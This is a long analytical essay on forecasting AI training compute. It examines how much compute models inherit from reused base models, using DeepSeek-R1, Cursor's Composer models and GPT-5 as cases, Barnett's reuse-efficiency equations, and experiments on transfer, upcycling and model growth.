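DeepSeek disclosed the cost of training R1 in the supplement to its *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports the cost as $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. R1's own training cost about 5% as much as the base. In dollars, R1's lineage compute is about 21 times its own-run compute, compared with 1.33 times for Composer 2.

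These costs can stand in for FLOP only if a dollar bought about as much useful computation in both stages, and it probably bought less in reinforcement learning. According to a Reuters report carried by CTV News, R1 trained for 80 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, or about 41,000 chip-hours. At that count, the $294,000 works out to about $7 per chip-hour, which is high for those chips, so the published cost probably covers other runs too. If some of those runs passed no weights to R1, its own-run compute was less than 5% of the base.

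R1's 80-hour run can also be compared with V3's pretraining without using prices. Epoch AI calculates that pretraining V3 took about 180,000 H800 chip-hours per trillion tokens. At that rate, the run's 41,000 chip-hours would cover about 230 billion tokens, a small fraction of what developers use to pretrain a large model.

The 6 million dollar figure is narrow too. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, points out that it covers only the chips for V3's pretraining run, and estimates that DeepSeek had spent well over 500 million dollars on hardware in its history. Much of that hardware was used for research, so the larger figure isn't a reason to raise the estimate of lineage compute.

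DeepSeek did most of the computation behind R1 a little before R1's own training run, so plotting R1 at its own-run compute would suggest that the company had trained a leading reasoning model for less than 300,000 dollars. Plotting Composer 2 the same way would be off by only a third, so a forecaster who has to prioritise should trace the bases of models like R1 first.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, where the base is secret

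OpenAI has not disclosed the size of its 2025 models GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, or which base models they started from. Epoch AI argues from rough costs and OpenAI's incentives that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, but gives no FLOP figure for either. For illustration, it supposes that OpenAI spent about $200 million on compute to pretrain GPT-4.5 and $2 million to post-train it. It estimates that with newer post-training methods, the same $2 million would give similar performance on a smaller model that cost only $20 million to pretrain.

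Converting dollars into FLOP requires more guesses. If a chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second costs 2 dollars an hour and reaches 0.3 of its peak, 200 million dollars buys 100 million chip-hours, or about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 3 dollars an hour and 0.2 of the peak, it buys about 4.8 × 10²⁵. The 200 million is also uncertain. In a footnote, Epoch AI puts the training of xAI's Grok 4 at around 500 million dollars and expects GPT-4.5 to have cost somewhat less. On these assumptions, GPT-4.5's compute could be from about 5 × 10²⁵ to nearly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

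The forecaster has to guess GPT-5's chain of models as well as the cost. OpenAI may have pretrained a new model for it or post-trained an existing one. The amount of post-training is also unknown. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, so a figure that is right for one model may be ten times too low for the next. The possibilities below use Epoch AI's illustrative figure of $20 million for pretraining.

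| Assumption about GPT-5 | Own-run (million dollars) | Lineage (million dollars) | Lineage ÷ own-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| New base, 2 million of post-training | 22 | 22 | 1 |
| Existing base, 2 million of post-training | 2 | 22 | 11 |
| New base, 20 million of post-training | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| Existing base, 20 million of post-training | 20 | 40 | 2 |

Own-run compute can be up to 11 times lower if OpenAI reused a base model, but lineage compute is the same either way. To estimate a closed model's lineage compute, a forecaster needs to know how large the base was, but not when OpenAI trained it or for which product. Own-run compute is harder to estimate from outside, even though it seems the simpler quantity.

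Epoch AI's ranking of GPT-4.5 above GPT-5 holds in every row, since GPT-4.5 comes to $202 million on either count. The ranking could reverse if OpenAI used GPT-4.5 to write training data for GPT-5. A forecaster who included GPT-4.5's $202 million would then put GPT-5's total between $224 million and $242 million.

### Finding out which models share a base

Outsiders could identify Composer 2's base because Kimi K2.5 is public. The Decoder credits users who noticed the connection and Moonshot employees who examined the model. When both the base and the new model are secret, outsiders have nothing to compare, and model names are an unreliable guide to which models share a base. Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 do, but GPT-5 almost certainly did not start from GPT-4.5's weights if Epoch AI is right that OpenAI post-trained a smaller model.

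At the June 2026 event, according to 机器之心, Cursor's chief executive Michael Truell said that OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8 all have fewer than 2 trillion parameters. Truell runs a competitor, and others soon questioned where the figures came from. Even if the figures are right, they do not show that the models share a base, because models with fewer than 2 trillion parameters can differ widely in size, and a developer can pretrain two models of the same size separately.

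Model size is better evidence against a shared base than for one. Truell also said that Anthropic was the only laboratory to have reached about 10 trillion parameters, with its Mythos model. If so, Mythos needed a new pretraining run and probably doesn't descend from the Opus models, although they may have supplied training data. Truell expects Anthropic to keep improving Mythos by adding reinforcement learning over the next one to two years. In that case, several later models would share one very large base, and the compute used in each model's own run would be a poor guide to the total compute behind it.

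## Calculating what repeated reuse can add

Composer 2.5 is the product of three training efforts, two by Moonshot and one by Cursor. A forecaster looking a decade ahead has to consider longer chains, in which every new model starts from the last one and inherited compute might grow to far exceed what a developer adds in a single run. In a 2023 report for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett models this case and concludes that inherited compute stays small relative to the latest training run, because training runs grow so fast.

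### Reuse through a teacher

Barnett begins with kickstarting, in which a new model learns from an older model's outputs early in its training and can then go on to surpass its teacher. No weights pass between the two. He assumes one training run a year. If C(n) is the own-run compute of run n and A(n) is its from-scratch equivalent, the model is

C(n) = r × C(n−1)

A(1) = C(1)

A(n) = C(n) + α × A(n−1)

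Here r is the factor by which compute grows from one run to the next, and α is reuse efficiency. The first model inherits nothing. Each later model has its own compute plus a fraction α of the previous model's total, including what that model inherited.

Substituting the last formula into itself again and again gives

A(n) = C(n) + α × C(n−1) + α² × C(n−2) + …

Since each run is r times smaller than the one after it, C(n−1) is C(n)/r, C(n−2) is C(n)/r², and so on. Dividing everything by C(n) leaves

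A(n)/C(n) = 1 + α/r + (α/r)² + …

Every term is α/r times the one before, so for a long chain the sum approaches 1/(1 − α/r), or

A/C = r/(r − α)

If earlier compute counts in full, α is 1 and the limit is r/(r − 1). Barnett reaches the same result by calculating the latest run's share of all compute used so far, which tends towards (r − 1)/r.

With the fourfold growth of the toy forecast, the first four runs look like this.

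| Run | Own-run compute | Equivalent at α = 1 | Ratio | Equivalent at α = 0.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.25 | 4.5 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 16 | 21 | 1.31 | 18.25 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 64 | 85 | 1.33 | 73.1 | 1.14 |

Last year's run adds a quarter to this year's compute, the run before that adds a sixteenth, and earlier runs add very little. Once the ratio of from-scratch equivalent to own-run compute has settled, both grow fourfold a year, so reuse raises the supply curve without making it steeper.

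This bonus is small even though kickstarting can save many training steps, because the saving applies only to reaching a level that an older model has already reached. In one experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos quote, the kickstarted model matched a model trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. If a student needs only a tenth of the usual compute to catch up with its teacher, α is about 0.9. When the next run is four times as large as the teacher's, the student skips most of the first quarter of the run, and the limit is 4/(4 − 0.9), or 1.29.

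### Barnett's table, and his other growth rates

The table below repeats Barnett's figures for the limit at α = 1 under four growth rates and adds the same calculation with newer estimates. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in the training compute of frontier language models at 5 times a year and growth in AI chips' performance per dollar at 1.49 times. For software, Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate of 3 times a year.

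| What grows | Barnett's yearly growth | Limit | Newer yearly growth | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.2× | 1.3× | 5× | 1.25× |
| Training compute and software | 10.5× | 1.1× | 15× | 1.07× |
| Chip performance at fixed spending | 1.3× | 4.1× | 1.49× | 3.0× |
| Chip performance and software | 3.3× | 1.4× | 4.5× | 1.3× |

In the third row, developers stop raising their budgets and only the chips improve. Each run is then about 1.3 times as large as the last, and all the earlier runs together come to about three times the latest one. (A growth rate of exactly 1.3 would give a total of 4.3 times the latest run, including that run itself. Barnett's 4.1 fits a rate of about 1.32 before rounding.) A chain with slow growth also needs many more runs to approach its limit. Three runs reach 99% of the limit at 4.2-fold growth but only 57% at 1.32-fold growth, where it takes eleven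 runs to pass 95%.

Barnett uses several growth rates in the same report. His table has current compute growth at 4.2-fold a year, but he later cites 130% a year, or 2.3-fold, for the compute of the largest training runs. At 2.3-fold the limit is 1.77, so reuse adds more than twice as much as it does in the table's first row. He then multiplies the 2.3 by 2.5-fold progress in computer vision algorithms to get growth of 475%, or 5.75-fold, and says the ratio cannot exceed 1.5, though the formula gives 1.21. One of his charts uses another rate, 380%, with an α of 0.9. His conclusion holds at all of these rates, but a forecaster who takes a number from the report should say which growth rate produced it.

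It also matters whether r describes physical or effective compute. Barnett suggests two ways to allow for better methods: lower α, or replace real compute with effective compute. They turn out to be the same correction. If methods improve g-fold between runs, then

rg/(rg − α) = r/(r − α/g)

So his 10.5-fold row, with α at 1, gives the same result as 4.2-fold growth with α at 0.4. Methods 2.5 times as efficient could repeat last year's training with 40% of the compute, so the old training is worth only 40% of its original compute today. A forecaster who lowers α for this reason and also switches to effective compute discounts the old run twice.

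### When old weights carry old methods

Barnett's other model covers what he calls model augmentation, where developers modify an old model and train it further, keeping its weights. Nothing has to be learned again, so there is no α. The cost is that weights belong to an architecture, and an old architecture may learn more slowly than a new one. He writes

A(n) = β × P(n) × C(n) + A(n−1)

P(n), the efficiency multiplier of the newest methods, starts at 1 and grows by a factor of g with each run. β is the share of that efficiency the developer can still get while building on old weights. A developer who trains from scratch gets P(n) × C(n).

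Suppose the first run used 1 unit, and a year later the developer has 4.2 units and methods 2.5 times as efficient. Training from scratch gives 10.5 units of effective compute. If β is 0.8, building on the old model gives 8.4 + 1, or 9.4, and the developer would have done better to throw the old model away. If β is 0.95 the result is about 11, slightly better than starting again. The break-even point is

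β = 1 − 1/(rg)

which is about 0.90 for these growth rates. Under the newer estimates of 5-fold and 3-fold growth it is 0.93. The faster the field moves, the less a developer can afford to lose by keeping an old architecture, because the inherited compute that makes up for the loss is a smaller share of the total.

In this equation the penalty does not build up. The ratio to a fresh start settles at β × rg/(rg − 1), so a chain that is worse at its second run is worse by a similar amount at its tenth. Barnett, however, describes the damage as compounding, which would happen if the old architecture gained only part of each year's improvement and never caught up. At 90% of each year's gain, new training on the old weights would be at 59% of current efficiency after five years, and the inherited compute would add back only about a tenth. Compounding seems more realistic for a developer who never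 changes the architecture, and it supports Barnett's expectation that developers will not reuse weights for more than a few rounds.

OpenAI ran something close to this experiment at large scale with OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), its developers kept one model in training for ten months while the game, the network and the training code changed. At each change, more than twenty times in all, they performed what they called "surgery", altering the network so that it behaved as before and could keep learning. The whole effort took about 770 petaflop/s-days, or 6.7 × 10²² FLOP, and the final model beat the world champions.

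The developers then trained a new model, Rerun, from scratch with the final version of everything. It took about 150 petaflop/s-days, roughly a fifth of OpenAI Five's 770, and won over 98% of its games against the old model, whose skill had levelled off. So with the final methods, OpenAI Five's from-scratch equivalent was at most a fifth of its lineage compute. This comparison understates the value of reuse, since much of the 770 went into finding out what the final methods should be. The developers estimate that restarting after every surgery would have taken 40 months. Reuse saved them time while they were still changing the task every week or two, even though it lowered final performance.

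### Whether earlier compute simply adds on

Both of Barnett's equations add inherited compute to new compute. Adding them implies that a model's performance depends on the total, and that each unit of new compute is equally effective whatever training came before it.

Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, tested a case where this fails. In upcycling, developers take an ordinary model, copy one of its components several times to make the "experts" of a mixture-of-experts model, and continue training. The researchers varied D₁, the tokens used to train the original model, and D₂, the tokens used after the conversion. The formula that best fitted the prediction error was

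error = K × D₁^(−a) × D₂^(−b + c × log D₁) + E

where K, E, a, b and c are positive constants. More early training lowers the error at the moment of conversion, through the first power. It also brings the exponent on D₂ closer to zero, so every later token helps less. The evidence for this second effect is uneven. Leaving out c tripled the fitting error for models with eight experts, two of them active, but barely changed it for models with four experts and two active.

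For a converted model whose original had a billion parameters, the two effects cancel at about 4 billion tokens. Training the original on 4 billion tokens and the converted model on another 4 billion gives the same error as training a mixture-of-experts model from scratch on 4 billion, so the reuse efficiency is zero. If the original and the converted model are both trained on more tokens, reuse does worse than training from scratch. In an earlier experiment by Komatsuzaki and colleagues, 0.4 trillion tokens after an original 2 trillion were worth about 2.4 trillion from scratch, which is close to plain addition. Liew and colleagues think model size and the amount of earlier training explain the difference.

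The models tested had at most 7 billion parameters, and the conversion adds a difficulty because the experts start as identical copies and have to diverge. Cursor avoided this difficulty by continuing to train Kimi K2.5 without changing its architecture. The finding is best taken as a warning about chains in which developers change the architecture along the way, which would probably be most chains over ten years.

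Barnett also treats α as a constant but says that it may depend on the scale of the models and on progress in methods. At 4.2-fold growth, cutting α from 1 to 0.5 lowers the limit only from 1.31 to 1.14, but at 1.3-fold growth the same cut lowers it from 4.3 to 1.6. Measured values of α, which vary a good deal between techniques, therefore matter most where budgets are growing slowly or the runs come close together.

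### Runs more often than once a year

The assumption of one run a year affects the limit more than it seems to, because r is growth per run, not per year. If compute grows 4.2-fold a year and developers build on the previous model every four months, compute grows by a factor of 1.61, the cube root of 4.2, between runs. At α = 1 the limit is then 1.61/0.61, or about 2.6, twice Barnett's 1.3.

| Time between runs | Growth per run | Limit at α = 1 | Limit at α = 0.8 | Limit at α = 0.5 |
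|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 17.6× | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| 1 year | 4.2× | 1.31 | 1.24 | 1.14 |
| 9 months | 2.9× | 1.52 | 1.37 | 1.21 |
| 6 months | 2.0× | 1.95 | 1.64 | 1.32 |
| 4 months | 1.6× | 2.63 | 1.98 | 1.45 |

The columns with α below 1 assume the same loss at every handover, however close together the handovers are. An α of 0.8 every four months leaves 0.51 after a year, so these repeated losses reduce the benefit of frequent reuse.

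The 2.6 is a ratio to the latest run, and the latest run may be smaller when runs come more often. If a developer has one growing cluster that only trains this chain, its lineage compute on any given date is the same whether it divides the year into one run or three. The ratio rises from 1.3 to 2.6 only because the last four-month run uses about half the compute of a year-long run.

The gain is real if each four-month run is as large as the compute trend predicts for its date. Frontier runs usually take less than a year, so a developer following Barnett's schedule would have months in which the chips did other work. Using those months for the same chain would bring the from-scratch equivalent to 2.6 times the trend, but the chips would not be available for that other work.

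*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, offers an outside guess that OpenAI's two recent large pretraining efforts were five to six months apart and that each large run takes three to four months. That would fit the six-month row if the later effort inherited the earlier one's weights, which the post does not say. Runs are also getting longer. Epoch AI finds that frontier training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year and expects it to reach nine months around 2027, beyond which longer runs stop making economic sense. Nine-month runs done back to back would lower the limit to about 1.5.

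Counting releases would exaggerate the number of links, since Cursor probably built Composer 2.5 from Kimi K2.5 and not from Composer 2.

### When growth is uneven

Real budgets do not rise by the same factor each time. The model handles this easily if r is allowed to differ from run to run. With b(n) for the ratio A(n)/C(n),

b(n) = 1 + α × b(n−1)/r(n)

This reproduces the ratios of real models at α = 1. Kimi K2.5's own training was about as large as Kimi K2's, so r is 1 and the ratio is 2. Cursor's training for Composer 2 was about six times as large as Moonshot's last stage, so the ratio is 1 + 2/6, or 1.33. DeepSeek-R1's own training used about a twentieth as much compute as its base, so r is 0.05 and the ratio is 21.

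R1's ratio is 21 because its own compute is small relative to its base's. At α = 1, its from-scratch equivalent is only 5% above the base's, so the ratio doesn't show that reuse is worth 21 times more than Barnett thought. Barnett's 1.3 applies to a series in which every run is much larger than the one before. A forecaster can use it for a supply curve that follows large pretraining runs, but not for post-training runs such as R1's.

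OpenAI has progressed slowly in some recent periods and quickly in others. It has published how well its base models since GPT-3.5 predict a fixed set of its own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's gains over that time came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. If OpenAI had used the same amount of pretraining compute each time and kept all of the earlier benefit, the ratio would have climbed from 1 to 2 to 3, and the predictions should have improved noticeably. OpenAI evidently was not accumulating pretraining this way, perhaps because it was training smaller models.

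Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate from the same data that the error has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did between 2022 and 2025. The faster effective compute grows from one run to the next, the less an older model can add. If a jump like this amounts to a tenfold rise between runs, a base with no inheritance of its own adds at most a tenth to its successor's effective compute.

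Growth could also slow, in which case reuse would add more. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have been expanding their compute faster than the world as a whole, which they cannot do indefinitely. Within a few years, their growth may depend on how quickly the industry makes chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If training compute grew at that rate, the limit would be 1.67 with yearly runs and 2.7 with runs every six months.

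### Models that speed up research

Barnett's one reservation about his conclusion is that his equations assume methods improve at a fixed rate, unaffected by the models themselves. If models help with AI research, a model that is slightly better because of reuse could bring forward the next improvement in methods, and the benefit of reuse would be larger than A/C shows. His example in 2023 was GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, and he left open whether this feedback would change the result.

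The feedback is much stronger now. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined it using internal evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted from the published version. According to the summary on the site Globaia, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving at clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI, mostly through help to human researchers. Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) takes this as evidence that extra research labour can roughly double the pace before a shortage of compute for experiments limits it.

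In Barnett's formula, faster progress in methods makes the reuse bonus smaller. If software efficiency rose ninefold a year instead of threefold, with training compute still growing fivefold, the limit at α = 1 would fall from 1.07 to 1.02, even though supply would grow 45-fold a year instead of 15-fold. Once models contribute to research, the ratio A/C no longer measures the full benefit of reuse. Part of it appears in P, the efficiency multiplier, where a forecaster would normally credit it to better methods.

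This calculation should count only the part of the speedup that depends on reuse. Developers who always trained from scratch would also have capable models to help with research, though those models would be somewhat weaker or arrive a little later. METR's estimate covers all AI assistance, so it shows that the mechanism Barnett worried about exists, but not how much reuse contributes to it.

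## Measuring how much earlier training carries over

Barnett's formulas need a value for α, which has to come from experiments. To measure it, a researcher needs the compute behind the old model (B), the compute added afterwards (N), and the compute a fresh model would need to reach the same score. The definition of the from-scratch equivalent then gives

α = (from-scratch equivalent − N) / B

Few experiments supply all three numbers. Many compare the reused model with a fresh model that received only N. If the reused model performs better, α is above zero, but the comparison doesn't show by how much.

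Suppose the new model does at least as well as its base on some test, and the base's developers had trained it efficiently for that test. The from-scratch equivalent is then at least B, so α is at least 1 − N/B, which is close to 1 when N is small. DeepSeek-R1's own training took about 5% as much compute as its base's, so α is about 0.95 or more on any such test. Once N is larger than B, the lower limit is zero and no longer constrains α. The runs in a timeline forecast are usually several times larger than the runs before them, so evidence that a new model can catch up with an old one with little additional compute is weak evidence about those runs.

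### First measurements in reinforcement learning

In the 2018 kickstarting experiment by Simon Schmitt and colleagues, a student caught up with an agent trained from scratch in about a tenth of the usual steps. This implies an α near 0.9 only if training the teachers took as much compute as training the agent from scratch. The experiment used several teachers, each an expert in one task, and training them all probably took more compute, which would make α smaller. Pistillo and Villalobos report that the student also went on to beat the from-scratch agent's final performance by 42.2%, but converting that gain into compute would require knowing how long a fresh agent would need to reach the same score.

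In 2022 Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues studied what they called reincarnating reinforcement learning, in which researchers use an existing agent to speed up the training of a new one. Pistillo and Villalobos report that this cuts the compute needed by a factor of 10 to 15 for matching the old agent and 2 to 5 for surpassing it. Matching the old agent implies an α of 0.90 to 0.93. For surpassing it, α depends on how far ahead the new agent gets. It is 0.5 to 0.8 if an agent trained from scratch could reach the higher level with about the old agent's compute, and 1 to 1.6 if it would need twice as much.

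α can exceed 1 because it is the compute saved divided by the compute spent on the earlier training. Pistillo and Villalobos also review model growth, in which developers enlarge a trained model and continue training, and put the savings at 20% to 76%. In one comparison, the grown model needed about half the compute of a regular run, although training the small model had taken only 1% of the total. That would make α 50 or more. But a newcomer could also train a small model first and then enlarge it, so a saving this large is better treated as an improvement in methods than as inheritance.

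### What a base is worth on a new subject

Language models brought a more precise way of measuring reuse. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, compared models that had first learned from ordinary text with fresh models of the same size, training both on a limited amount of Python code. For each pretrained model they worked out how much code a fresh model would have needed to reach the same prediction error. Subtracting the code the pretrained model had actually used gives the "effective data transferred". When code was scarce, it followed a power law:

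effective data transferred = k × P^a × D^b

Here P is the number of parameters, D is the amount of code used in fine-tuning, and k, a and b are constants fitted to the results. Pretraining in effect multiplied the fine-tuning data. On a fixed amount of code, models trained from scratch eventually stopped improving as they got larger, while pretrained models kept improving, though more slowly.

The formula has no term for the amount of pretraining, which the researchers did not vary, so it cannot supply α. Barnett filled this gap in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024). He fitted a law of the form

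error = (A × D₁^(−a) + G) × D₂^(−b) + E

where D₁ is the amount of pretraining, D₂ is the amount of fine-tuning data, and the other letters are constants. G is what Barnett calls the transfer gap. With unlimited pretraining the first term in the brackets disappears and G remains, so general pretraining can only ever do so much for a particular task. If the benefit has a ceiling while B keeps growing, α must eventually fall towards zero. Barnett did not fit a law for model size, so he could not say whether larger models have a smaller gap.

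*Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (2026) has since provided figures that give α directly. To choose a learning rate and batch size for training an 8-billion-parameter model on 55 billion new tokens, the researchers tested the model on the new text before training it further. They estimated that a model trained from scratch would have needed 7.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP to predict that text equally well. They put the compute for the 55 billion new tokens at 2.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. At the same compute per token, the model's original 6 trillion tokens took about 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP, so α is about 0.003. The same calculation gives 0.02 for a smaller mixture-of-experts model.

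Even so, the inherited compute is substantial because the bases are so large. Adding it raises the 8-billion-parameter model's total to 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, a third more than its own run, and makes the smaller model's total 2.8 times its own run. These values may be too low because they measure only what the base could do before it saw the new text, and a base might also help the model learn that text faster.

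DatologyAI (2026) got much higher values from a different comparison. It trained models with a billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens of general text, then fine-tuned them on 300 million tokens of music notation, mathematical proofs or chemistry. It trained other models on a mixture that included the specialist data from the start, then fine-tuned them in the same way. The second group matched the first group's best result with 1.75 times fewer pretraining tokens for music, 1.56 times fewer for proofs and 1.40 times fewer for chemistry. A newcomer free to choose the mixture would therefore need only about 114, 128 and 143 billion tokens to match the 200 billion general tokens, which makes α about 0.57, 0.64 and 0.71.

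The gap between 0.003 and 0.6 comes mostly from differences in the newcomer's training data. DatologyAI's newcomer has only 300 million specialist tokens and must learn nearly everything else from general text, much as the base did. In the other comparison, the newcomer has plenty of the new text and can skip general pretraining. Forecasters should expect a higher α for skills with scarce data than for skills with abundant data.

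### Enlarging a trained model

Developers who want a bigger model trained on the same kind of data can enlarge an old one. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sunk Costs*, tested this with a mixture-of-experts model of 3 billion parameters. They took checkpoints from 8,000 to 96,000 steps into its training, doubled the number of layers in each by copying every layer in place, and trained each enlarged model for another 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A model of the enlarged size trained from scratch with the same 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP scored 38.8% on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests. The model enlarged from the 24,000-step checkpoint scored 46.0%, and the one from the 96,000-step checkpoint scored 48.5%.

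The researchers then fixed the total compute, so a model grown from a later checkpoint had less new training. Most of the grown models did about as well as a fresh model trained with the full total, and some did slightly better. Matching a fresh model that used N + B means, by definition, that α is about 1. Models grown late did worse. One grown after 64,000 steps, whose base had already used roughly 19 times the compute usually considered efficient for its size, finished at 46.1%, against 47.7% for one grown after 8,000 steps. Wang and colleagues advise spending at least about as much compute after growth as before it.

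Their largest experiment is less useful for estimating α, but it is better evidence that growing a model can take it past its predecessors. They trained a 17-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens, enlarged it to 35 billion parameters for another 300 billion tokens, then to 70 billion for a final 100 billion. The final model scored 64.2%, 5.6 points above the original model and 6.2 points (10.6%) above a model trained from scratch with the same additional compute. The comparison with the model trained from scratch leaves out the 7 × 10²¹ FLOP used to train the 17-billion-parameter model, so it shows only that α is above zero.

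Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, found narrower benefits. They widened ordinary language models to as many as 1.2 billion parameters and compared them with fresh models given the same new compute. Doubling the parameter count was the most reliable choice. Beyond some larger factor, the fresh model did just as well, so α had reached zero. The advantage was greatest when the enlarged model trained on fewer than 20 tokens per parameter, and it shrank with longer training. Many recent models train for far longer than that, including Qwen3-8B, which trained on about 4,500 tokens per parameter. Mallik and colleagues treated the compute behind the base model as unknown, so their results give the value of α only where it reaches zero.

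They connect the limit to loss of plasticity, the tendency of a network to become worse at learning new things after long training. Signs include neurons that no longer respond to any input and weights that keep growing. Their method of enlarging a model shrinks the old weights to 40% of their size, fills the new positions with zeros and adds random noise everywhere. This worked better than Net2Net, an older method that copies neurons so that the enlarged model initially behaves exactly like the small one. In their language models, Net2Net's early lead had disappeared by the end of training. If loss of plasticity is the problem, α depends partly on technique, and better ways of restoring plasticity could raise it.

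Some developers already build such chains. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a model that grew from 2 billion parameters to 5, 9 and then 120 billion, with each stage starting from the final checkpoint of the previous one. The last step enlarges the model 13-fold, far more than the doubling that Mallik and colleagues recommend, though their tests did not cover mixture-of-experts models. Developers can therefore make such a jump, but measuring α would also require a 120-billion-parameter model trained from scratch for comparison.

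### Saturation in longer training

Liew and colleagues found that when they converted ordinary models into mixture-of-experts models, more early training made each later token less useful. The same interaction appears in simpler kinds of reuse. In *From Acceleration to Saturation*, Liew and Kato (2025) tested models of up to 1.1 billion parameters in four settings: continued pretraining on code, continued pretraining on mathematics, widening models, and stacking extra layers on top. The same formula gave the best fit in all four.

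Liew and Kato also tested the assumption behind setting α to 1, which is that training simply adds up, so the model's error depends on D₁ + D₂, the tokens before and after the change. When the second stage used code, the additive formula had a typical error of 0.021, against 0.0016 for the formula with the interaction. For mathematics the figures were 0.024 and 0.0017. The interaction formula was also more accurate than a law of the same form as Barnett's, though by much less. They expect simple addition to hold when the second stage uses the same kind of data as the first. An α of 1 is therefore reasonable for a developer who just trains the same model for longer, but doubtful for one who changes the subject or the size of the model.

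Extending their fitted curves gives estimates of when reuse stops helping. Suppose a developer trains a 100-billion-parameter model on 13 trillion tokens, doubles its size by stacking, and trains it on 13 trillion more. The result is only as good as a double-sized model trained from scratch on the second 13 trillion, so α is zero. If both models are trained further, the one trained from scratch does better. Similarly, with more than 300 billion tokens of code, a new model trained only on that code does better than a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained on 10 trillion tokens and then trained on the same code.

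These are long extrapolations, since a 100-billion-parameter model is about 90 times larger than any Liew and Kato trained. The direction of the effect is better supported than the exact thresholds. The effect persisted when they mixed some of the old data into the second stage. It also persisted when they started from a checkpoint whose learning rate had not yet fallen, which makes the learning-rate schedule an unlikely cause. They know of no theory that explains the effect.

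### Working out α from a published curve

Liew and colleagues published fitted curves for both fresh and converted mixture-of-experts models, so a forecaster can calculate α from them. Take an original model with a billion parameters and a converted model that uses two of its eight experts for each token. With the terms for model size filled in, the curves are

fresh model: error = 32.0 × D^(−0.161) + 1.343 + 0.165

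converted model: error = 16.3 × D₁^(−0.043) × D₂^(−0.085 + 0.000798 ln D₁) + 0.837 + 0.165

Suppose the original model trained on 100 billion tokens and the converted one on another 10 billion.

1. Put D₁ = 10¹¹ and D₂ = 10¹⁰ into the second curve. The error is 2.236.
2. Find the D at which a fresh model has the same error. The first term of its curve must equal 2.236 − 1.343 − 0.165, or 0.728, which happens at about 16 billion tokens.
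3. Subtract the new training. The old model was worth 16 − 10, or 6 billion tokens.
4. Convert tokens to compute. The mixture-of-experts model uses about 1.75 times as many parameters per token as the original, so those 6 billion tokens would have taken as much compute as 10.5 billion tokens of the original training.
5. Divide by the 100 billion tokens behind the base. α is about 0.11.

The table repeats the calculation for less and more new training on the same base.

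| New tokens (billions) | Fresh tokens for the same error (billions) | Fresh ÷ new | α in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 16 | 1.6 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 85 | 0.85 | −0.27 |

In the first row α is only 0.05, yet the model performs as if its new training had been 3.6 times as long. In the last row the developer would have done better to train from scratch. A forecaster should count the inherited compute as zero in such a case, because a developer can always discard the old model. Rounding in the published constants could shift the token figures by tens of per cent, so the last row may be close to break-even.

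Conversion to a mixture of experts is an unfavourable case, and the evidence on it conflicts. The experiment by Komatsuzaki and colleagues gives an α of about 1, counted in tokens, but Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2024 that fresh training caught up sooner. If Liew and colleagues are right that model size and the amount of earlier training explain the disagreement, the experiments measured different points on one curve, and no single α will suit every run in a long forecast.

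### Pretraining and later reinforcement learning

Most of these studies measure how well a model predicts text, but developers increasingly improve models through reinforcement learning. Cursor's experiment with a smaller Qwen model suggests that gains in prediction carry over to reinforcement learning, since versions that predicted code better went on to earn more reward. The experiment varied the amount of continued pretraining, not the amount of original pretraining, so it tests only the last step, from better prediction to higher reward.

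*Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) tests the earlier link. The researchers took checkpoints from the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters, and trained each on a series of reasoning tasks that required looking further and further ahead. Each run stopped at 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The checkpoint from step 100,000 completed the stage with a lookahead of 24 using about a ninth of the compute that the checkpoint from step 1,000 needed. It also reached a lookahead of 57, while the two earlier checkpoints tested stopped at 27.

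The checkpoint from step 1,000 had 1% as much pretraining as the one from step 100,000, yet it completed an easier stage with about an eighth of the compute that a randomly initialised model needed. Much of the benefit came from a small part of the original training, so α per unit of compute is high at first and lower later. If the same pattern holds for a heavily trained base like Kimi K2.5, that base would count for much less than its full compute.

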